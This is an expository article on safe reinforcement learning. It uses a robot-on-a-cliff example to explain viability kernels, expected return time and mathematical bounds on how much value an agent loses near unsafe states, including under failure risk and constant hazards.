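# Bounding value loss near unsafe states in safe reinforcement learning

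## What do value, safe set and return time mean?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain states, such as a collision or a burnt-out motor. Most researchers in the field study how to meet that requirement. A narrower question is how much reward an agent loses by merely coming close to a forbidden state. Such an agent has not violated the requirement, but it has to spend time getting away and may run some risk of never getting away. Mathematical upper limits on this loss rest on a few definitions, which a small example makes concrete.

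### A robot near a cliff

A robot stands on a line of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. Cell 0 lies over the edge of a cliff, and a robot that goes there stays there for good. Cells 8, 9 and 10 form a charging area. At each step the robot can move one cell left or right, or stay put. Every move succeeds on cells 3 to 10, where the ground is firm. Cell 2 is loose gravel, so whatever the robot attempts there, it slides to cell 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise the move goes as intended. Cell 1 is ice that slopes to the edge, so every action there ends in cell 0. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the charging area and 0 for any other step.

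Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a practice task adapted from Sutton and Barto's textbook, has an agent cross a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one side. An agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start. The robot on the line, by contrast, cannot restart after a fall, and its reward is 0 from then on.

A description like this one is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (the cells), actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To compare policies, we need a single number for a whole stream of rewards. This is usually a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1.

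The optimal value V\*(s) is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can obtain from state s. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so V\*(s) cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook with the same conventions, that a single policy attains V\* from every starting state, and that this policy depends only on the current state. The normalised value v(s) = (1−γ)V\*(s) always lies between 0 and 1, which makes values under different discount factors comparable.

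In the charging area, the robot collects a reward of 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.9, V\* = 10 and v = 1 there. From cell 3, it walks for five steps without reward and then charges forever, so V\*(3) = 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 5.90 and v(3) ≈ 0.590.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent looks. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret discounting as a process that continues with probability γ after each step and otherwise stops. The effective horizon is the average length of this process, 1/(1−γ) steps, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. Later rewards still count, and at γ = 0.9 those after the first ten steps carry 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the total weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same term for a stricter quantity, the number of steps after which the remaining normalised reward is at most some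 chosen η. For η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 44 steps. From here on, "effective horizon" always means 1/(1−γ).

### Permitted and yet doomed

The unsafe set U contains the forbidden states, here only cell 0. Every other cell is permitted, including cell 1, but no action the robot can take from cell 1 satisfies the rule "never step into U".

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) handles this with viability theory, a branch of control theory about staying inside a set forever. The safe set S is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. A state is at risk if it is outside U but no policy starting there can avoid U with certainty. Cell 1 is at risk, and so is cell 2, though a robot on the gravel still escapes nine times in ten.

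A state can have a high reward even when damage is already unavoidable. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), which calls at-risk states "supercritical", uses a simplified gas turbine in which high fuel means high output but also a humming that can wreck the machine. Damage corresponds to a reward below −1. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 4, the reward is about 3.0, more than twice the optimal policy's average of 1.166. If the operator then cuts the fuel as fast as the model allows, the next reward is about 1.3 and the one after it about −2.9. Holding or raising the fuel doesn't prevent the damage either.

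Finding S takes no cleverness when the states are few. Start with all permitted states. Delete every state that has no action keeping the agent inside the current set with probability 1, and repeat until nothing more goes. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the step as

K(k+1) = K(k) ∩ Pre(K(k)),

where Pre(K) is the set of states with at least one action that leads into K for certain. For the robot:

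- K(0) is cells 1 to 10.
- Cell 1 goes first, since all its actions end in cell 0. K(1) is cells 2 to 10.
- Cell 2 goes next, because each of its actions can end in cell 1. K(2) is cells 3 to 10.
- On cell 3 the robot can stay put or walk right, so cell 3 survives, as does everything beyond it. The procedure stops with S = {3, …, 10}.

Each intermediate set K(k) contains the states from which the agent can certainly stay out of U for the next k steps. Cell 2 belongs to K(1) because one step from the gravel cannot reach the edge. In a finite MDP, each round before the last deletes at least one state, so the procedure must end. For continuous state spaces, Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to the safe set under mild conditions, including that the permitted set is closed. They also point out that when a program learns the sets from data, wrongly deleting a state is harder to correct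 than wrongly keeping one, since later rounds can delete states but not restore them. A wrong deletion can also cause further deletions.

The deletion test depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If the gravel gave way once in a million steps instead of once in ten, cell 2 would still drop out of S. In a finite MDP, S is therefore the same whether chance or an adversary picks among the possible next states. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the viability kernel against an adversary who controls the disturbances. Because the test requires safety to be certain, S can be small when almost any transition is possible.

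It also means that some statements from the deterministic theory need care when applied to random systems. Without randomness, a system that leaves the kernel fails within finite time. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) repeats this claim for random dynamics, but there leaving the kernel guarantees only a positive probability of failing within finite time, as in the gravel example.

Authors don't all mean the same thing by "safe". In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the safe states are all those that are not failures, including doomed ones. That paper's viable states need only avoid failure with high probability over a limited number of steps, so the gravel would count as viable with a tolerance of 0.1. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) likewise call the states that currently satisfy the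 constraints the "safe set", and they define a separate feasible set for each policy.

### Return time and value drop

A state in S can still have a low value. Cell 3, for example, is perfectly safe but has a normalised value of only 0.590. The shortfall is measured against the reference set C, a set of good states to which the agent tries to return. For the robot, C is the charging area. In the turbine work of Hans and colleagues, the comparable set is a known, safe region of operation, and a separate backup policy is used to steer the plant back there.

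The return time τ is the number of steps until the agent first reaches C. It depends on the policy and on chance. T is its expected value. A robot that walks right from cell 3 needs exactly five steps, so T = 5. From cell 2, the robot returns in six steps with probability 0.9 and never returns with probability 0.1, so T is infinite.

The value drop at a state s is the lowest optimal value in C minus V\*(s). The lowest value is the right one to use because an agent on its way back may not be able to choose where it enters C, and whatever the entry point, it can count on at least that much. With γ = 0.9 the robot's line looks like this:

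| Cell | Status | T | v(s) | Value drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | in C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | in S | 1 | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| 5 | in S | 3 | 0.729 | 2.71 |
| 3 | in S | 5 | 0.590 | 4.10 |
| 2 | at risk | infinite | 0.478 | 5.22 |
| 1 | at risk, doomed | infinite | 0 | 10 |

The question is then how far the optimal value at a state near U can fall below the values in C, given limited knowledge of the MDP, such as an estimate of T. Three things can lower the value at such a state.

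Some of the loss comes from time, because the robot earns less while it walks back than it would in C. All of the loss at cell 3 is of this kind. At cell 2, some of the loss also comes from risk. If the gravel were firm, cell 2 would have a normalised value of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. The possibility of a slide multiplies this by 0.9, which leaves 0.478. Of the total normalised loss of 0.522 at cell 2, time therefore accounts for 0.469 and risk for 0.053. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the loss from time falls to zero, but the loss from risk grows to 0.1 because a fall is a trap, a state whose entry permanently lowers the best long-run average reward.

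The remaining cause is the safety rule, which can forbid good actions. Suppose cell 3 also has a launcher that throws the robot into the charging area with probability 0.95 and over the cliff with probability 0.05. Using it has a normalised value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, far better than the 0.590 from walking. A robot that must avoid U with certainty has to walk, so it loses 0.265 in value. The original example has no such loss because the best policy from any cell in S is already safe. With the launcher, V\* differs from the best value among safe policies, so any statement of a bound must specify which of the two it concerns.

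In most problems the return time τ is random, so its average T does not determine the value on its own. Jensen's inequality relates the two. It states that for a convex function, one whose graph bends upwards, the average output is at least the output at the average input. The function γ^t is convex in t, so the average discount weight is at least γ^T. Suppose a return takes 2 or 8 steps with equal probability, so that T = 5. With γ = 0.9, the two discount weights are 0.810 and 0.430, which average 0.620, while the weight for exactly 5 steps is 0.590. The average is higher because arriving three steps early gains 0.220 and arriving three steps late loses only 0.160. For a discounting agent, an unpredictable return is therefore never worse than one that always takes T steps. The return-time bound relies on this, since a bound computed as if τ always equalled T is conservative.

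Jensen's inequality is less helpful when applied to the time until a safety violation. In one limiting case, the risk measure of Hao and colleagues is the expectation of γ^N, where N is the step of the first violation. The inequality shows that this expectation is at least γ raised to the mean of N, so a long mean time to failure does not guarantee a low discounted risk.

### Hard avoidance and expected cost

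So far the robot has had to avoid U with certainty. This requirement, called hard avoidance, is not the most common in the field. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. One of the most popular is the constrained MDP, which assigns a cost to undesirable events. The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected discounted cost below a set limit.

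If the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it goes over the cliff and the budget is 0.05, using the launcher once has an expected discounted cost of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The constrained MDP therefore permits it, although about fifty in every thousand robots fall. Discounting loosens the limit further. A fall at step 29 has a discounted cost of 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, so a policy that is certain to drive the robot over the edge stays within the budget if it waits until then. Hao and colleagues similarly object that expected cost is an aggregate and does not directly show whether the current state or action is pushing the agent towards a violation it can no longer avoid.

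A constraint on expected cost can still limit the probability of harm if the costs are well chosen. To keep the probability of any unsafe step in an episode of n steps to at most p, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − p/n to each unsafe step and −p/n to each safe one. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus p. If the expected total is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most p, and so is the probability of having any. With discounting, this probability can exceed p by an amount of order p·n·(1−γ), unless the constraint is tightened to compensate. Meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the cost constraint. For example, an agent that enters U with probability 0.01 and then spends 20 steps there meets a 5% limit on the probability of entry, but its expected number of unsafe steps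 is 0.2, which exceeds the 0.05 that the cost constraint allows.

Hard avoidance and the constrained MDP are equivalent when the budget is exactly zero. Costs are never negative in the standard formulation, so their expected sum can be zero only if the agent incurs none. Massiani and colleagues use this equivalence to write safety as a constraint on discounted risk. Any positive budget lets the agent accept some probability of entering U in exchange for more reward.

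## How much value can be lost while the agent returns to better states?

The robot loses 4.10 in value on its five-step walk from cell 3 to the charging area. This kind of loss is bounded in any MDP where some policy is certain to take the agent from its current state to the reference set C in a finite expected time T. (Returns that can fail need further conditions, which the next section covers.) In a finite MDP, T is finite whenever a policy that looks only at the current state is certain to reach C, because the probability of not having reached C after t steps shrinks exponentially with t.

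### Return first, then act optimally

Call any such policy a return policy. It doesn't have to be good in any other respect. Now imagine an agent that follows it from a state s outside C, reaches C for the first time after τ steps, and acts optimally from then on. Let x be the state in which it enters C, let m be the lowest optimal value in C, and write E[…] for an expected value. Then:

1. V\*(s) ≥ E[discounted rewards on the way + γ^τ V\*(x)], because no policy has a higher value than V\*(s).
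2. The right-hand side is at least E[γ^τ V\*(x)], because rewards are never negative.
3. That is at least m·E[γ^τ], because V\*(x) ≥ m wherever the agent enters C.
4. That is at least m·γ^T, by Jensen's inequality.

The value drop m − V\*(s) is therefore at most m(1 − γ^T). Since m cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), it follows that

value drop ≤ (1 − γ^T)/(1−γ) ≤ T.

In normalised value, the drop is at most 1 − γ^T. When T is a whole number, the last inequality holds because (1 − γ^T)/(1−γ) is the sum 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), which has T terms, none above 1, so it is at most T. For fractional T, it is Bernoulli's inequality, which requires T ≥ 1. This holds because an agent outside C needs at least one step to reach C.

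On the original line, the bound for cell 3 is (1 − 0.9⁵)/0.1 = 4.10, which equals the true loss. If the robot's wheels instead spin with probability 0.2 at each attempted move on firm ground, leaving it in place, it needs 5/0.8 = 6.25 steps on average to get from cell 3 to the charging area. The bound is then 10 × (1 − 0.9^6.25) ≈ 4.82. The true loss is 4.78, because each completed move multiplies the value by an average discount weight of 0.72/0.82 ≈ 0.878, and five moves leave 5.22 of the original 10.

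Step 1 relies on switching from the return policy to an optimal policy when the agent reaches C. The combined policy needs memory, because the optimal policy may lead the agent out of C again, and the agent must then keep following it instead of switching back. This doesn't affect the bound, because V\*(s) is also an upper limit for policies with memory. The bound holds if a return policy exists, even if the agent doesn't know one. But it only limits the loss of an optimal agent, and an agent that hasn't yet learned how to return can lose much more.

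Step 2 leaves out any reward the agent earns on the way. If the agent earns at least c on every step outside C, the normalised drop is at most (v_m − c)(1 − γ^T), where v_m = (1−γ)m is the lowest normalised value in C and c is no larger than v_m. A robot that earned 0.5 per step while walking to the charging area would lose half as much. The formula also covers penalties: if the reward on each step away could be as low as −1, so that c = −1, the five-step walk could lose 8.19 instead of 4.10. Adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change the bound, because it shifts v_m and c equally. Rewards between −1 and 0 therefore give the same bound as rewards between 0 and 1.

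Step 3 uses the minimum over C because using an average can overestimate the plan's value. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the agent enters C either after 1 step, at a state worth 4, or after 11 steps, at a state worth 10, with equal probability. This plan is worth about 3.37. Multiplying the average discount weight (0.607) by the average entry value (7) gives 4.25, which is too high because the agent reaches the better state later. Using the lowest entry value (4) instead gives 2.43, which is a valid lower bound.

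The value drop compares s with the worst state in C. Comparing s with the best state instead adds the difference between the highest and lowest values in C. If the robot's reference set also includes cells 6 and 7, the walk from cell 3 takes only three steps, but m falls from 10 to 8.10. The bound on the value drop is then 8.10 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 2.20, and adding the difference of 1.90 within C gives 4.10, the same as before. A larger reference set shortens the return but lowers the value on arrival. In this example the two effects cancel, but only if m stays in the formula. With 1/(1−γ) in place of m, the total would be 2.71 + 1.90 = 4.61.

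The proof also works for an agent that must avoid the unsafe set U with certainty. In that case, the return policy must be safe, the agent follows the best safe policy after reaching C, and m becomes that policy's lowest value over the states in C.

### The same result without Jensen's inequality

For a whole number t,

1 − γ^t = (1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(t−1)) ≤ (1−γ)t,

so γ^t is at least 1 − (1−γ)t. Applying this to every possible return time and averaging gives E[γ^τ] ≥ 1 − (1−γ)T. With step 3, V\*(s) ≥ m − (1−γ)m·T, and because (1−γ)m is at most 1, the value drop is at most T.

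Zurek and Chen (2026) prove the bound this way in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. The return-time bound is one of the tools they use to study how many samples a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. They use a single target state instead of a set, so their bound has no minimum. They describe the result as a discounted version of an exercise in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, and credit a 2017 paper by Wei, Hong and Lu with an earlier bound on the difference in value between any two states.

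The linear bound is simpler, and for short returns it gives away very little. For γ = 0.99, where values lie between 0 and 100, the two compare as follows:

| T | Jensen bound, (1 − γ^T)/(1−γ) | Linear bound, T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.56 | 10 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 200 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 500 |

Once T exceeds the effective horizon of 100 steps, the linear bound gives no useful limit, because two values between 0 and 100 differ by at most 100. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, call this limit of 1/(1−γ) the naive bound. The smaller of T and 1/(1−γ) is at most 1.58 times the Jensen bound, and this ratio is largest near T = 1/(1−γ).

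The linear bound is better than Jensen's only when the expected return time T is between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent starts in C half the time and one step away from it otherwise, so T = 0.5. The line 1 − (1−γ)t meets the curve γ^t at t = 0 and t = 1 and lies above it in between, so the linear bound on the average discount weight is exact and Jensen's is slightly too low. This happens only when averaging over several starting states, because a fixed starting state never has an expected return time between 0 and 1.

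Learning algorithms need a version of the bound that applies to estimated values. Park, Kwon and Lee (2024) give one in *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation*, for a learner that does not know the transition probabilities. The learner keeps a set of plausible probabilities and plans with the most favourable ones. Planning starts from the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ), in every state and runs for a fixed number of rounds. If the true parameters lie within the learner's confidence set, the resulting estimates differ by at most D between any two states. Here D is the diameter, the longest expected travel time between two states under the fastest policy for each pair.

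The proof above, which uses Jensen's inequality, also gives this result with two changes. First, the true probabilities are among the plausible ones, so the optimistic plan is worth at least as much as following a real return policy. Second, planning starts from the highest possible value and the estimates never rise between rounds, so an estimate from an earlier round is at least as high as the final one. The final estimate at s is therefore at least E[γ^τ] times the final estimate at the target. It is lower than the final estimate at the target by at most (1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ), which is at most D.

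D on its own is good enough for this purpose because nearly all of the improvement over the naive bound comes from using the return time at all. Park and colleagues set 1−γ to the square root of d/(D·n), where d is the number of features that describe a transition and n is the number of steps the learner will take. With d = 10, D = 100 and a million steps, the effective horizon is about 3,160 steps. The naive bound would then let estimates differ by 3,160, the linear bound by 100, and the Jensen bound by 98.5.

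A high value can also be evidence that the agent returns quickly. Zurek and Chen consider an auxiliary problem in which the only reward is for reaching a goal state g. Any policy's value in this problem is at least 1/(1−γ) minus its expected time to g, so the value is high if the agent can reach g quickly. They then use the converse to show that an agent can still reach every state in a model estimated from samples. If the value of the goal problem stays well above zero in the estimated model, some policy must reach g in that model.

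As an example of the reverse implication, suppose γ = 0.99 and one policy has a normalised value of at least 0.5 in the goal problem from every state, which means that E[γ^τ] ≥ 0.5. Runs that take more than 138 steps to reach the goal contribute less than 0.25 to this average, since 0.99¹³⁸ ≈ 0.25. The policy must therefore reach the goal within 138 steps with probability at least 0.25. If it fails, it again has at least this probability of succeeding in the next 138 steps. The expected time to the goal is then at most 4 × 138 = 552 steps. This estimate is loose, but it is useful when T is unknown because it gives a limit on T from a measured value.

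### How fast value rises on the way back

The reasoning that bounds the total loss at a state also shows how much of that loss the agent recovers with each step. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed policy that earns 1 for every step begun in a chosen set C and 0 for every other step, as the robot does. Let V be the value of this policy, and suppose the policy's expected time to reach C is at most H from every state under consideration.

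Since the agent earns nothing on the way, step 2 of the proof becomes an equality, and V(s) = E[γ^τ V(x)]. After one step, the agent has one step fewer to go, so the same future rewards carry one factor of γ less. The expected rise in value is

E[V(next state)] − V(s) = (1−γ)·E[γ^(τ−1) V(x)].

The agent earns a reward of 1 on arrival, so V(x) is at least 1. The remaining time τ − 1 has a mean of at most H − 1, so by Jensen's inequality the expected rise per step is at least (1−γ)γ^(H−1).

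This is the return-time bound in another form. With no reward outside C, V(s) equals γ times the expected value of the next state, so the expected rise in value is V(s)(1−γ)/γ. Any lower bound on V(s) therefore gives a lower bound on the rise. The lemma of Abate and colleagues corresponds to the case m = 1.

Setting m = 1 covers a policy that enters C and leaves immediately, but the resulting bound is very pessimistic for an agent that stays. Such an agent's value on arrival is 1/(1−γ), which cancels the factor (1−γ) and makes the rise at least γ^(H−1). On the robot's line with γ = 0.9, the value rises from 5.90 at cell 3 to 6.56 at cell 4, an increase of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, whereas the general lemma guarantees only 0.066. Abate and colleagues give an example in which the agent stays. A number starts at 100, and each step halves it and adds noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The number comes within 1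 of zero after seven steps and remains there, and the smallest rise along the way is γ⁶.

A minimum rise in V is useful because it can prove that the policy brings the agent to C. Define W(s) = 1/(1−γ) − V(s), which is never negative. Outside C, W falls by at least some fixed amount ε per step on average. It cannot keep falling like this forever without going below zero, so the agent must reach C with probability 1. A function like W is called a supermartingale certificate, after the supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. The theorems of Abate and colleagues cover a much wider class of requirements, such as visiting one region again and again while never entering another.

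For the robot, W equals the value drop because every cell of the charging area has the maximum value. The certificate then gives both a lower and an upper bound on the expected return time T. The linear bound gives W(s) ≤ T, and since W falls by at least ε per step on average until the robot returns, T ≤ W(s)/ε. At cell 3, W is 4.10 and ε is 0.656, so T lies between 4.10 and 6.24, and its true value is 5.

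Abate and colleagues checked their certificates on a 20-by-20 grid with walls and holes. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to either side with probability 1/6 each. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that meets it with certainty and one that doesn't, calculated the values exactly and tested the certificate at every state the policy can reach. Every certificate for a satisfactory policy passed, and all the others failed. PRISM, a separate program that calculates the probability of meeting a requirement, confirmed all of the results. When the requirement was to reach a certain region without ever falling into a hole, the unsatisfactory policy succeeded with probability 0.45.

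All of these values were exact, and estimated values may cause problems. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the guaranteed rise is only 0.0037 per step on a scale from 0 to 100, so an error of 0.002 in the estimated values could hide it. Abate and colleagues leave to future work whether neural networks can estimate values precisely enough for such a check.

### How tight the bound is

Take γ = 0.99 and T = 10, and let the agent earn nothing on the way and 1 per step after it arrives. The Jensen bound on the loss is 9.56. How much the agent really loses depends on how the return time varies around its mean:

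| Return time (mean 10 in each case) | Average discount weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 steps | 0.904 | 9.56 |
| Probability 0.1 of arriving at each step | 0.908 | 9.17 |
| 1 step with probability 0.99, otherwise 901 steps | 0.980 | 1.99 |

The fixed walk attains the bound, so no tighter bound is possible when only γ and T are known. The second row has a geometric return time, which means the agent has the same chance of returning at each step. Its loss is T/(1 + (1−γ)(T−1)) = 10/1.09 ≈ 9.17, only 4% below the bound, even though the return time has a standard deviation of 9.5 steps.

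In the last row, the bound is almost five times too high. The rare return of 901 steps accounts for 9.01 of the 10 steps in the mean. But the agent can lose at most 1/(1−γ) = 100 during a return of any length, so a 1% chance of the slow return adds only 1.00 to the expected loss. The quick returns add the other 0.99. As the slow return becomes rarer and longer, with the mean kept at 10, the loss approaches 1. A mean of 10 is therefore compatible with any loss from just above 1 up to 9.56.

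The mean return time can even be infinite while the loss stays small. Suppose the return takes 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 8 steps with probability 1/8, and so on. The agent returns with certainty, but the mean T is infinite, so neither the Jensen bound nor the linear one is useful. The actual loss is about 6.8. This distribution of return times requires infinitely many states, so it cannot occur under a fixed policy in a finite MDP, but it can occur in the continuous state spaces common in robotics.

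Replacing m by 1/(1−γ) also loosens the bound whenever the agent cannot stay in C. To construct problems that are hard to learn, Zurek and Chen use pairs of states, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, where most actions switch between the two with a small fixed probability. With a switching probability of 0.1 in both directions and γ = 0.99, the return time is geometric with mean 10. The good state has value 52.4 and the bad one 47.6, a difference of 4.81. The bound with m is 52.4 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 5.01, while the bound with 1/(1−γ) is 9.56. It is therefore better to use an upper limit on the values in C when one is known, even if it is rough.

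Given the whole distribution of τ, there is no need for Jensen's inequality at all. The proof can stop at step 3, where the value drop is at most m(1 − E[γ^τ]). With m at its maximum, this equals

P(τ > 0) + γ·P(τ > 1) + γ²·P(τ > 2) + …,

where P(τ > t) is the probability that the agent is still away after t steps. Without the discount factors, the sum would be T. The exact quantity is thus a discounted expected time away from C, in which a step counts for less the later it comes. For an agent that earns nothing on the way and the maximum in C, and that has no better way back, it is the true loss.

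The discounted time away, L(s), is 0 for states in C. For any other state, it is 1 plus γ times the expected L of the next state. Setting γ = 1 gives the equations for T, so L takes no more effort to calculate than T. When the transition probabilities are known, there is little reason to use the mean return time T instead of L.

Discounting can also change which return policy looks best. Suppose the agent can choose between the fixed ten-step walk and a shortcut that takes 1 step with probability 0.98 and 1,001 steps otherwise. The shortcut takes 21 steps on average, so an agent that minimises T would walk. But the discounted time away is 2.98 for the shortcut and 9.56 for the walk. Since the bound holds for every return policy, we can use the policy with the smallest discounted time away, which here is the shortcut.

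Partial knowledge of the distribution of return times also helps. If return times are short compared with the effective horizon, increasing their variance lowers the loss by roughly (1−γ)/2 times the increase. The geometric return has a variance of 90, so this rule predicts a loss 0.45 below that of the fixed walk, and the actual difference is 0.39. For the return of 1 or 901 steps, whose variance is about 8,000, the rule predicts a reduction of 40, which can't be right because the loss was only 9.56 to begin with.

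A percentile of the return time gives a more robust bound. If the agent gets back within k steps with probability at least 1 − q, then E[γ^τ] is at least (1−q)γ^k, and the normalised drop is at most 1 − (1−q)γ^k. In the example where the return takes 1 or 901 steps, k = 1 and q = 0.01 give a limit of 0.0199, or 1.99 in unnormalised value. This matches the true loss to two decimals and can be computed without knowing how long the slow returns take.

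## What changes if the agent may fail to return?

The expected return time T from the gravel of cell 2 is infinite, because one run in ten never gets back and any nonzero chance of never returning makes the average infinite. T would still be infinite if the gravel gave way only once in a million steps. With T infinite, the bound for certain return would allow a normalised drop of 1 − γ^∞ = 1, which is already the maximum for any state.

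Planning researchers have the same trouble with stochastic shortest path problems, in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) points out that if every policy may end in a dead end of infinite cost, all policies have infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them. One remedy is to assign dead ends a finite cost. Another is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then minimise cost among the policies that achieve that maximum. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the second remedy, which differ in whether a failed run counts as zero cost or as the cost incurred before the goal became unreachable.

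Discounting already sets a finite price, since even a robot that never returns loses at most 1/(1−γ).

### Separating failure from delay

Let p be the probability that the return policy never reaches C, and let T′ be the average return time over the runs that do reach it. In a finite MDP, T′ is finite for any policy that looks only at the current state and has some chance of success. A failed run contributes at least 0 to the value, so the first three steps of the earlier proof survive if γ^∞ counts as 0. Jensen's inequality then applies to the successful runs alone:

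V\*(s) ≥ m·E[γ^τ] = m(1−p)·E[γ^τ | return] ≥ m(1−p)γ^T′.

Since m is at most 1/(1−γ), the normalised drop is at most

1 − (1−p)γ^T′ = (1 − γ^T′) + pγ^T′ ≤ (1−γ)T′ + p.

The term 1 − γ^T′ is the loss from time and pγ^T′ is the loss from risk. For cell 2, p = 0.1 and every successful return takes exactly six steps, so the bound before the last inequality equals the true loss:

| γ | Loss from time | Loss from risk | Total | Simple bound, (1−γ)T′ + p |
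|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.053 | 0.522 | 0.700 |
| 0.99 | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.153 | 0.160 |
| 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.106 |

As γ increases, the robot loses a smaller share of its value to the walk, because it misses only six steps of reward out of a longer future. A fall loses all future reward, so the share lost to the risk of falling stays near 10%. In unnormalised value, the bound is T′ + p/(1−γ). At γ = 0.999, the walk contributes 6 to this bound and the risk of falling contributes 100.

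The values of p and T′ must come from the same policy. The launcher on cell 3 throws the robot either into the charging area or over the cliff, with p = 0.05 and T′ = 1, while walking has p = 0 and T′ = 5. At γ = 0.9, combining the walk's p with the launcher's T′ would give a limit of 0.1 on the normalised drop, but the true drop is 0.145.

T′ is also a poor objective on its own. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) studies how to maximise the average reward over successful runs, among all policies with any chance of success. A robot that minimised T′ in this way would use the launcher even if it worked only once in a hundred attempts.

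The proof also assumes that rewards after a fall are never better than the rest of the scale allows. It is easy to break this assumption by accident. Many programs end the episode at a failure, which amounts to a reward of 0 from then on. If a programmer then subtracts 1 from all rewards, the robot gets 0 per step in the charging area and −1 elsewhere, but the shift doesn't affect rewards after a fall because the episode has ended. From cell 3, the robot can go over the edge in three steps or reach the charging area in five, and it gets 0 forever after either one. With γ = 0.9, jumping is worth −2.71 and walking −4.10, so the optimal robot jumps. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) gives similar examples in which adding a constant to the rewards reverses the best behaviour. The earlier claim that such a shift is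 harmless holds only if the shift also applies to U.

### A constant hazard on the way back

Sometimes the danger is spread over the whole route, as when a robot crosses a slope with occasional rockfalls. Suppose that at every step outside C, a catastrophe occurs with probability δ, whatever the agent does. Let τ now be the return time the policy would have without the hazard, and T its mean. The agent survives t steps with probability (1−δ)^t, so it survives the return with probability E[(1−δ)^τ]. This is the expression from the return-time bound with 1−δ in place of γ, and Jensen's inequality again gives a lower bound, (1−δ)^T.

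With discounting included,

V\*(s) ≥ m·E[(γ(1−δ))^τ] ≥ m(γ(1−δ))^T,

and the normalised drop is at most 1 − (γ(1−δ))^T, which is at most (1−γ+δ)T. On the way back, the hazard therefore acts like a lower discount factor. Take T = 10, δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.999. The product γ(1−δ) is 0.998001, its tenth power is 0.9802, and the drop is at most 0.0198. The linear formula gives 0.02. Time and hazard contribute about equally here, but only the contribution of time disappears as γ approaches 1. The hazard's contribution settles at 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996.

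Averaging the lengths of successful returns underestimates T, because the agent is more likely to fail during a long return. In the earlier example, the return takes 1 step with probability 0.99 and 901 steps otherwise, so T = 10. If δ = 0.001, the agent completes a 901-step return only 41% of the time, and successful returns take 4.7 steps on average. The agent fails with probability 0.0069, which is below the correct limit of 0.00996 but above the limit of 0.0047 obtained by using 4.7 as T.

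Discounting can also be treated as a hazard, because it is equivalent to a process that stops with probability 1−γ at each step. Chatterjee and colleagues formalise this for an agent that must reach a target before entering a failure set. Maximising the discounted reward for arrival is the same as maximising the probability of arriving before the agent fails or the process stops. In the example, discounting and the hazard can each stop the process at any step, and the agent has about a 98% chance of getting home before either does if the return takes ten steps.

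If the step length can vary, rates are more convenient than probabilities per step. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses the discount factor exp(−λΔt), where Δt is the step length and λ is the discount rate. If a catastrophe occurs at a constant rate h, the probability of surviving a step is exp(−hΔt), so the two rates add to λ + h.

This works only for a constant hazard. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), only a constant rate makes the chance of surviving another minute independent of how long the agent has already survived. If the hazard varies from state to state, the bound still holds with δ set to the highest hazard on the way, though it may then be very loose.

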